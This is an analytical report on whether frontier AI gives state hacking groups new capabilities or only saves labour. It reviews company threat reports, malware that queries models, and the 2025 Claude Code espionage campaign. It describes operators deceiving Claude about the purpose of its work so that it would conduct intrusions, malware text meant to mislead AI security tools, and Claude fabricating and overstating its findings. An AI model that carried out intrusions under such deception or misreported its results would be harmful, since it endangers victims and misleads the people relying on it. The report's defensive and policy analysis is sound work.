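# Frontier AI and state hacking groups: a real advance or a productivity boost?

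## State hacking groups and what would count as a real advance

State hacking groups are teams that break into computer networks for a government, usually to spy. Some have used commercial AI models since at least 2023, and the companies that run the models, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publish reports on the misuse they catch. Through early 2025 those reports described hackers who worked faster but gained no new abilities. Since late 2025 they have described AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps toward a goal with little human direction) carrying out much of an intrusion themselves. In the best-known case, which Axios covered in *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), suspected Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Observers disagree on whether this is a real advance for state hackers or just saves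 them a lot of labour, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they disagree about what would count as an advance.

Defenders would prepare differently for a productivity boost than for a real advance. A ministry that faces more of the same attacks has to take familiar steps sooner, such as installing security updates and retiring systems that vendors no longer support. The heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave this advice in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), and warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Attackers who can find unknown flaws are harder to stop, because there is no update to install and the ministry has to detect them after they get in.

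Governments have to decide whether to restrict the models. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the US National Academies list controls on access to leading models and export limits on critical hardware among the ways to gain time, but think such measures are unlikely to be comprehensive or durable. Restrictions would hinder a state more if it had no other way to get the ability than if it could get it by hiring more people.

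### An espionage operation, stage by stage

Security specialists call state hacking groups advanced persistent threats, or APTs. The glossary entry *advanced persistent threat* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period and adapts when defenders resist. Such an adversary usually wants to stay inside a network and keep taking information out, though the definition also covers sabotage and positioning for later sabotage. The definition isn't limited to governments, but TechTarget's *What is an advanced persistent threat (APT)?* notes that nation-states are the more common source of such attacks.

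Criminals mostly want money quickly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations by Google's response team, reports that the pace of criminal and espionage groups diverged in 2025. Criminal groups sought immediate impact and tried to stop victims from restoring their systems, while sophisticated espionage groups tried to remain in systems undetected for as long as possible.

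An invented example shows the stages of the work. Suppose a government will spend the next year negotiating fishing rights with a neighbour and wants to read the mail of the neighbour's fisheries ministry throughout. It assigns a team of ten, who begin with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the ministry, whom those people write to, and which of its systems face the internet. Meanwhile, programmers prepare tools that the ministry's security software will not recognise. The team then gains first access, perhaps when an official opens a convincing message. This gives them only that official's computer, and the mail is on a server elsewhere, so they have to move through the network while keeping a hidden line of communication open. Finally, they copy the mail, month after month, and analysts pick out the few messages that bear on the talks.

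*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides the same sequence into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the tools), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

Much of the fisheries operation is labour that takes patience more than talent, such as going through staff lists or, for readers who know the language, sorting stolen mail. Preparing the tools takes skill, as does moving through an unfamiliar network without setting off an alarm, where one mistake can end the operation. Skilled people are also scarce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper on how AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, cites a 2017 finding by Ablon and Bogart that turning a known flaw into a working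 attack takes about three weeks on average, and that researchers who specialise in this become less effective after about three years.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind also asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts to estimate roughly what each stage of thirteen famous attacks would cost a specialist of median skill to repeat without AI. On average, preparing the tools accounted for about 36 percent of the total cost, reconnaissance for 19 percent, and installing the tools on the victim's machines for only 3 percent. Actions on objectives, the stage that includes copying out the data, accounted for 18 percent, or 11 percent without the SolarWinds attack of 2020. These are a few people's estimates about exceptional attacks, only four of which the study classed as state espionage, and the fisheries team would probably spend less on its tools. Still, the estimates suggest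 that AI could save a state group money on both the drudgery of reconnaissance and the expert work of building tools.

### Four claims that the debate runs together

Suppose the team used to need six months to reach the ministry's mail and needs six weeks with an AI model, or still needs six months but reads the mail of five ministries. Either change is an **efficiency gain**, meaning the team carries out the same kind of operation faster, more cheaply or against more targets.

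Now suppose a well-maintained security device protects the ministry's mail. The team has no zero-day for it, meaning a flaw the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Nobody on the team can find one, and the government's few specialists are busy with more important targets. If an AI model finds the flaw and the team gets in, the team has a **new capability**, an operation it could not have carried out with the staff and money it could realistically obtain. That staff includes people it could borrow, so if a sister agency had been willing to lend two specialists, the model would only have saved their time.

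Some writers define a real advance differently. A sceptic writing in Lawfare looked for state attacks with AI that produced "previously impossible outputs" and found no game-changing ones. The fisheries operation would fail that test even with the new flaw, since state hackers could already read a ministry's mail. Contributors to Just Security set the threshold by scale, as an AI system that can conduct, from start to finish, operations that now need roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. A large intelligence service can already run such operations with people, so the system would increase its capacity, while a small service would gain an ability it never had.

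A large enough gain in efficiency can also be hard to distinguish from a new capability. Translating stolen messages is ordinary work, but a state with only twelve people who read the language could not translate a million of them before a round of diplomatic talks ends. If a model can, the state learns things it would otherwise have missed.

Whether hackers gain an **advantage over defenders** depends on how the ministry uses AI. If its security staff use similar models to find the flaw first, or to spot the intruder on the second day, the hacking team may work five times as fast and still read less mail than before. Scholars call this the offense-defense balance. Assessing it requires data on outcomes, such as how often intrusions succeed and how long they last once both sides have the tools. Logs of what hackers asked a model to do do not contain that data.

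Finally, the team might gain or lose an **advantage over other attackers**. If a lone criminal with little training can now reach the ministry's mail too, the state team is no worse at its job, but its lead has shrunk, which is what levelling means here. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected uneven gains in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024), which assessed highly capable states, middling attackers and less-skilled hackers for hire separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts the case for levelling strongly, saying that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Writers who cite evidence of levelling to show a state advantage are mixing two claims, because that evidence supports the claim that AI helps attackers but counts against the claim that it helps state groups *more than others*.

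### Uplift, and the comparison it needs

The usual word for AI's contribution is uplift. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks at it in terms of speed, scale and depth. For the fisheries team, speed means six weeks instead of six months, and scale means five ministries instead of one. Depth is less precise, but a natural reading is how far the team gets into each network and how much of the stolen material it can use.

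Rodriguez and colleagues split the idea differently, into throughput uplift (more attacks, faster) and capability uplift, which they describe as improving skills so that more actors can launch sophisticated attacks. Capability uplift covers both one group gaining a new capability and many groups becoming closer in skill, so a finding of "capability uplift" can be true even if the best state groups gain no new capabilities.

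All these definitions require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model, but nobody can run the fisheries operation both ways. Records of a real intrusion may show that an AI agent did most of the work without showing whether ten people would have done it just as well a month later. Uplift also depends on the attacker. A task that would have defeated a lone criminal may be a week's routine work for an intelligence service, so the same logged activity can mean large uplift for the criminal and little for the service.

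One way to judge what AI adds is to first estimate what attackers would do with little or no AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) builds this baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the baseline.

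The other way is an experiment with a control group. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 participants the same hacking challenges and gave half of them access to AI models. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges with or without AI.

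That result went out of date within months because the participants had used 2025 chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, and it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both studies concern people with far less skill than a state group, and no one was defending the target systems. They provide considerable evidence about how AI helps less skilled attackers catch up, but almost no direct evidence about what an experienced espionage team gains.

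### Where the evidence comes from

Most evidence on state groups comes from the AI companies, which can see what a user asked for and what the model did, but each company sees only the use of its own models. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Hunt described a China-linked espionage campaign that used both Claude Code and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Cybersecurity News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic's records could cover only the Claude Code activity in such an operation.

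The companies cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, or models that a state builds for itself. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) considered building their own models an option for skilled attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing, since those attackers have the best reasons and means to avoid being watched. Some capable groups still appear in the company reports.

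The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. They selected accounts that had left enough detail to analyse, and they don't give the total number banned. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year, though they grant that better detection may explain part of the rise.

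Companies have commercial reasons both to publicise AI attacks and to play them down. A story about a model that can run an intrusion is bad publicity for its developer but also advertises the model, and a security firm that warns of AI attacks may sell the defence. Companies also publish these reports voluntarily. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and earlier founded Meta's threat-disruption team, warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone gives them a reason to continue or requires them to.

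Security firms and incident responders examine victims' networks and, with luck, the attackers' own servers. Hunt's researchers found an open directory containing operator logs and victims' source code. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a criminal operation that surfaced only because the AI system exposed its own working files by mistake. Such finds over-represent careless attackers, so they are less likely to include a disciplined state group.

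Investigators often can't see from a victim's network whether the attackers used AI. A phishing message looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Responders have caught AI in use when the malware itself called on a model. In one case that Mandiant investigated, a password-stealing program ran prompts through an AI tool already on the victim's machine. Early traces are also often gone by the time anyone looks. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) cites intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in networks of a kind that commonly keep logs for 90 days.

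Some sources that look independent rely on information from the AI companies. Verizon's annual study of data breaches said in 2025 that there was evidence of attackers using generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves" (quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). Anthropic supplied some of the analysis for the 2026 edition. Agreement between Verizon and Anthropic that attackers use generative AI is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

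Attributing an attack to a state is a judgment, and careful authors word it as one. British intelligence assessments tie phrases such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility" to fixed ranges of probability. Anthropic calls its attribution of one 2026 operation "consistent with public reporting" that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard. Western agencies have attributed that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, so the operation's connection to Russia depends on both links being correct.

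Other cases have weaker evidence of state involvement. In August 2026 the Israeli firm Dream reported that AI agents had attacked government agencies in the Asia-Pacific region, after it found an online archive of 1,395 files, according to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026). Dream did not name a group. According to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*, its evidence of the attackers' origin was their use of simplified Chinese, which does not distinguish state hackers from criminals, contractors or students in mainland China.

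AI can narrow the skill gap between state groups and other hackers, which makes state operations harder to identify. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic says this sign is no longer reliable. Its September report describes an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, who collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company.

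## The case that AI only makes state hackers more productive

On this view, AI is a useful tool for hackers who could already do the work. Supporters of the view rely on what AI companies saw state hackers do with their models from 2023 to the end of 2025, and on an argument about what limits a strong intelligence service.

### The first five groups

In February 2024, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* described five state-affiliated groups whose accounts OpenAI had closed. Microsoft names state groups after weather: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea.

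Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar imaging and got help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet looked for experts on North Korea, asked about publicly known software flaws and drafted text probably meant for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up a password or installing malware). Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, also wrote phishing messages, including one made to look as if it came from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The group also asked for help with code and with avoiding detection on a machine it had already broken into.

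The two Chinese groups were still exploring how to use the model. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, debugged code, wrote phishing text and asked about commands used after breaking into a system. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, researched ways to hide programs on a computer, and asked about intelligence agencies and notable people, as one might with a search engine. It also asked for code that looked malicious, which the model refused to write.

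Microsoft reported that neither it nor OpenAI had seen "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques, and described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers. Outside experts working with OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4 and found that it added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what free tools without AI already offered. OpenAI considered the five groups' behaviour consistent with that result.

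Microsoft found these users by starting from infrastructure it already associated with known groups and passing the leads to OpenAI. This method would have missed a group that hid its connection to the accounts. Microsoft was tracking 160 state groups at the time and presented the five as a sample.

### Google's study of Gemini

A year later, Google studied many more groups. For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), analysts at Google Threat Intelligence Group matched technical traces of known government-backed groups to activity on the Gemini web application. They then examined the prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the team did the research during 2024.

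Hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini. Iranian groups used it most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30 percent of Iranian use. Iranian groups researched defence experts and organisations, looked up known security flaws, and wrote and translated phishing material. Chinese groups asked questions an IT administrator might ask, though many of the answers would help an intruder move deeper into a network. North Korean groups researched targets and worked on malware. They also drafted cover letters, probably to help North Koreans get jobs at Western companies under false identities. Russian groups used Gemini little. One asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language and adding encryption to code.

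Press reports gave different totals for the groups. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* reported more than 40, while The Hacker News reported over 57 "threat actors". Google gave no total, but both figures match sums of its country counts. It listed more than 20 Chinese hacking groups, more than 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian, or at least 42 in all. Adding the 15 groups from Iran, China and Russia that ran propaganda and other influence operations gives 57, so the larger figure doesn't count hacking groups alone. Neither figure includes hackers from the other countries, for which Google published no numbers.

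Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". For skilled attackers, it compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that security testers use to imitate attackers and that real attackers also use. These toolkits save experienced teams from building routine parts themselves. Less skilled attackers could also learn from the models and build tools sooner.

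Gemini's safeguards explain part of this result. The model helped with ordinary coding and research but refused more elaborate or openly malicious requests, and hackers failed to bypass the safeguards by pasting in publicly available prompts. So the study measured what state groups could get from a chatbot with safeguards, which may be less than the same model could have provided without them. Google also didn't know why so few Russian groups used Gemini. They may have avoided an American service where they could be monitored, or used Russian models or models on their own machines.

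### OpenAI's later reports

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about hacking in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October. The company had disrupted over 40 networks of all kinds since its first report. It found that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working, and saw "no evidence of new tactics" in the hacking cases.

The most relevant case involved Chinese-speaking operators whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. OpenAI thought their activity was consistent with work for Chinese intelligence. They used ChatGPT to write phishing messages in several languages and to debug their tools, and OpenAI judged that they were mainly after "incremental efficiency". Even with ChatGPT's help, they were careless. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's communications but then used a simple fixed key,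 and they left implausible contact details in their phishing messages. They also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead.

OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 have mostly covered misuse other than hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and influence operations. The closest it comes to espionage is a set of accounts, probably Chinese, used to draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts. The June and August reports concern Chinese and Russian influence campaigns, and the newest, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), concerns Russian and Iranian ones. OpenAI's latest verdict on hacking in this series is therefore from October 2025. The later reports neither reverse it nor test it on newer models.

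### Why cheaper labour might not extend a state's reach

Company reports can show that state hackers gained little from the models of the time. To expect the same of better models, one needs a reason why the help that AI provides isn't the help these groups lack. The argument goes like this:

1. A strong intelligence service already has skilled hackers, tools and analysts.
2. Its operations are limited mainly by how hard it is to stay hidden, to control what happens inside someone else's network, and to judge which risks are worth taking.
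3. AI mostly supplies labour, such as code, research, translation and text, and does little about those difficulties.
4. AI therefore lets the service run more operations but does not let it reach targets that were previously beyond it.

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces, gives reasons to accept the first premise. He breaks a state's capability down into people, exploits (ways of using software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts most weight on people, including analysts, testers, linguists and lawyers as well as hackers. States that have such an organisation spent years building it. A chatbot that can explain a known flaw adds little to what their staff already know.

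Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) supports the second premise. It argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of an operation's effects, and control over them. Improving one tends to make the others worse, because attackers are working inside a system they don't fully understand, and its owner may discover them at any time. Maschmeyer illustrates this with Russian operations against Ukraine. If he is right, a team that uses AI to work faster may have less control. However, his theory is mainly about operations meant to disrupt or damage, and a spy who only copies mail has less need for intense effects.

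Attacking more targets can make hackers easier to detect. If the fisheries team attacks five ministries instead of one, five sets of defenders have a chance to notice. If one of them finds the team's tools, it can warn the others. To avoid this, the team would have to build separate tools for each ministry or attack fewer of them.

An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, made a mistake of judgment like this in 2025. It asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and the encryption key, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). That gave Google a view into the campaign and helped Google disrupt it.

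A March 2026 Microsoft report described AI as helping attackers work faster and at larger scale, while human operators still chose the targets and objectives and decided what to deploy, according to VPN Central's summary, *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack chain*.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because extra labour can make intruders stealthier. Writing new tools for each target makes an intruder harder to recognise, but states have rationed that work because it takes experts. Preparing tools was the largest cost in the estimates that Rodriguez and colleagues collected. If a model can do it cheaply, the fisheries team can afford five separate sets of tools and no longer has to choose between attacking more targets and staying hidden.

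The first premise doesn't hold for every state either. TEMP.Zagros, which had previously relied on public tools, used Gemini to research custom malware. Google called the group's move to custom malware "an evolution in the group's capability". A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to navigate cloud systems it didn't know well. Google's evidence doesn't show whether these groups could have borrowed people with the right skills, so either change may be only an efficiency gain. The argument is much more convincing for the largest services than for a mid-sized one with few experts.

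British intelligence assessments fit this narrower version. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack, with less-skilled hackers gaining most because they started from a low base. In May 2025 it extended the forecast to 2027, expecting better versions of existing methods to produce more intrusions with greater impact. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part. It also judged that only highly capable states had the money, training data and expertise to exploit AI fully in advanced operations. By that forecast, AI could be a productivity boost and still favour strong states over other attackers.

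### Malware that queries a model

Critics of the productivity view reply that its early evidence is out of date. The studies of 2024 and January 2025 looked at people typing questions into chatbots, so they can't show what an agent would do inside a network. Google revised its verdict in November 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy malware with new AI features. Sandra Joyce, who heads the group, wrote more cautiously that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

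The table lists the five families of malware that Google described in November 2025, and a sixth, HONESTCUE, that it added in February 2026.

| Malware | Role of AI | Status | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model supplies commands for collecting documents and system information | Used in operations | Russia's APT28 |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's machine help it search for passwords and other secrets | Used in operations | None named |
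| FRUITSHELL | Built-in text tries to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in operations | None named |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites its code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental | None; file names suggest criminals |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes ransomware scripts as it runs | Experimental | None named |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini writes code that fetches and starts other malware | Probably a proof of concept | None known |

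Only PROMPTSTEAL has a named state user, APT28. This group, also called Forest Blizzard, had used OpenAI's models for satellite research and basic scripts. In June 2025 Google found the group using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware, disguised as an image generator, requested commands from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

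This was a new technique, but it did not give APT28 a new capability in the sense used here. Malware has long collected documents and system details, and a programmer could have written the commands into PROMPTSTEAL beforehand. Having a model generate them may make the program harder to recognise, but the program then depends on an outside service that defenders can watch for. Still, the case weakens the claim that state hackers use AI only as an office assistant. It also shows a state group using a model that neither OpenAI nor Google runs.

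In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described most state use of Gemini as a way to work more productively. Critics of Anthropic's report from the same month made a similar case about the Claude Code campaign. Three months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) stated that state groups had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That standard is harder to meet than the "novel capabilities" standard of January 2025, because a group could gain an ability it lacked before without altering the whole landscape.

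The cases from that report show heavier use than a year earlier. The Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, at every stage of its operations, and tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. APT31, another Chinese group, used Gemini to automate its analysis of possible weaknesses in specific American targets. APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. Google could now connect some of this activity to real campaigns, but it had not yet seen attackers use the autonomous agents that one underground tool advertised.

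Those observations come from the last quarter of 2025, so they support the productivity view only for the models that state groups had then. Google's reports from May 2026 on contain more evidence for the opposing view, that AI is a real advance.

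## The 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign and the dispute over it

Most state hackers in the early reports asked a chatbot for help and then did the hacking themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that used Claude Code to do most of the hacking, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The public account of the campaign comes from Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the company's shorter post with the same title.

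The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

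Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its origin, targets that fit known Chinese interests, and activity that matched Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, added in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers. He said he could not disclose all the evidence. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

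A private contractor could keep office hours just as a ministry could, so the case for state sponsorship depends mostly on the technical overlaps and the choice of targets. Neither the November report nor Graham's testimony gives enough detail for outsiders to check that evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic referred more cautiously to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

### How people and Claude divided the work

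People first built a framework, a program that passed tasks to many instances of Claude, connected them to security tools and tracked progress. Klein called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human labour. The operators also deceived Claude about the purpose of its work.

The table follows the six phases in Anthropic's report.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
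|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings before Claude went further |
| Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the actual break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Authorised the use of credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
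| Collecting data | Searched databases, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take out and keep |
| Documentation | Kept records that let operators resume the work or hand it over | Apparently passed access to other teams for longer operations |

Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Its report called the operation the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Klein later told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Republican members of the House Committee on Homeland Security called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the press release announcing the hearing. These last two descriptions fit the table better, because Claude worked largely alone within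 most phases but a person usually decided whether to start the next.

Anthropic inferred Claude's independence partly from the pace of its activity. The company's post originally put the peak at thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". No one could type requests that fast, so software must have been sending them. The pace doesn't show how much of the work was useful.

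### What the 80 to 90 percent figure implies

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on work of the intrusions, and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Suppose one attempted break-in used to take 100 hours of human labour. If people still have to put in 20 hours, the same staff can make five times as many attempts. If they have to put in only 10, they can make ten times as many. In general, if *h* is the share of the original human effort that remains, output can rise at most 1/*h* times:

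- 1/0.2 = 5
- 1/0.1 = 10

Checking Claude's results reduces this gain. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, Claude reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. If *c* is the time spent on checking, as a share of the original effort, the limit becomes 1/(*h* + *c*). Adding ten hours of checking to ten hours of other human work would cut the gain from ten times to 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or five times. With 20 hours of other work, the same checking would cut it from five times to about 3.3.

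The formula assumes that human time is the only bottleneck and that Claude's work is as good as the human work it replaces. It also treats Anthropic's percentages as shares of the time people would have needed, although the company based them on request volumes and patterns of activity. Finally, it leaves out the time spent building the framework. If that took 300 hours and the group used the framework on 30 targets, it would add ten hours per target and reduce a fivefold gain to about 3.3-fold.

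The gain also depends on what Claude replaced. State-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years, as Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, pointed out in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. If ordinary scripts had already cut the 100 hours to 50, and Claude cut those 50 to 20, Claude's own contribution was a 2.5-fold gain.

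Anthropic's report also gives timings for two tasks. Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. To extract data from a database, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond in each task, and so do the high ends, Claude worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator.

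One person might therefore be able to supervise 18 to 30 such tasks at once. Anthropic didn't estimate how long a person would have needed to do the same tasks, so this range doesn't measure the labour saved. The timings also leave out the work of building the framework and choosing targets. An operator who approves a database haul after five minutes probably hasn't checked much of it.

Graham gave Congress a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. The 80 to 90 percent figure implies a tenfold gain only at its upper end, and only if checking Claude's results takes no time. Graham also told Congress that checking false results limited the group's effectiveness, so the real gain was probably smaller than tenfold, though still large for a team short of skilled people.

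### The objections

Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that help others look for the same attacker. Anthropic's November report had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it therefore contained no actionable intelligence. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out, defenders could not tell whether the group had attacked them too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's output was.

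Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing may help those organisations protect themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, isn't independent confirmation because its detailed list of techniques comes from Anthropic's account. The entry describes the group only as "likely China nexus". Martin noted that Anthropic did include indicators in its September 2026 report on later operations.

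Critics also objected that the attackers used ordinary tools. Anthropic reported that they relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security testing tools, and Beaumont noted that defenders already had ways to detect the techniques. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the attackers could have gained similar efficiency from existing frameworks and scripts. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity professional, observed in The Stack that many organisations still fail at basics such as strong passwords and software updates, so attackers can defeat them with simple scripts.

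Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, replied to this kind of criticism in Live Science. He agreed that the attacks were trivial, but thought the important change was that AI largely directed the sequence of steps. Unlike a script, which follows steps written beforehand, Claude could choose its next action based on what it had just found. That could save labour when every target has a different network. The group's use of ordinary tools is therefore a good reason to doubt that it gained new techniques, but less reason to doubt that it saved time.

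Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic gave no exact count, but if five of the 30 succeeded, the success rate was one in six. Suppose each attempt took 20 hours of human labour with Claude and 100 hours without it. Each successful break-in would then take 120 hours with Claude, and a team working by hand would have to succeed five times out of six to match that. A team that spends less labour on each attempt can therefore fail more often without using more labour per break-in, but attacking more targets raises the risk of detection.

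Claude's fabricated findings are strong evidence against full autonomy, and Anthropic called them an obstacle to it. They are weaker evidence against usefulness, because operators can catch some of them easily, for instance by trying a password to see whether it works. It's harder to notice that Claude has overlooked a valuable document, or to tell whether a supposedly secret file is already public. Fabrication therefore probably wasted more of the group's time in judging stolen material than in breaking in.

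Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, he asked why models would give attackers 90 percent of what they want while other users have to deal with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. But Anthropic's percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much of that work succeeded. Anthropic reported that the attackers had to deal with hallucinations too. They could also tolerate more failures than a professional tester, who has to give a client accurate results.

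Legitimate users were also using AI for useful security work that year. Researchers at New York University used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, CyberScoop reported. An AI tool from the startup XBOW topped leaderboards for finding security flaws. These examples make Anthropic's account more plausible, though they don't confirm it. Software packages that let AI agents operate many security tools were also available, but heise noted that they still needed a lot of human expertise.

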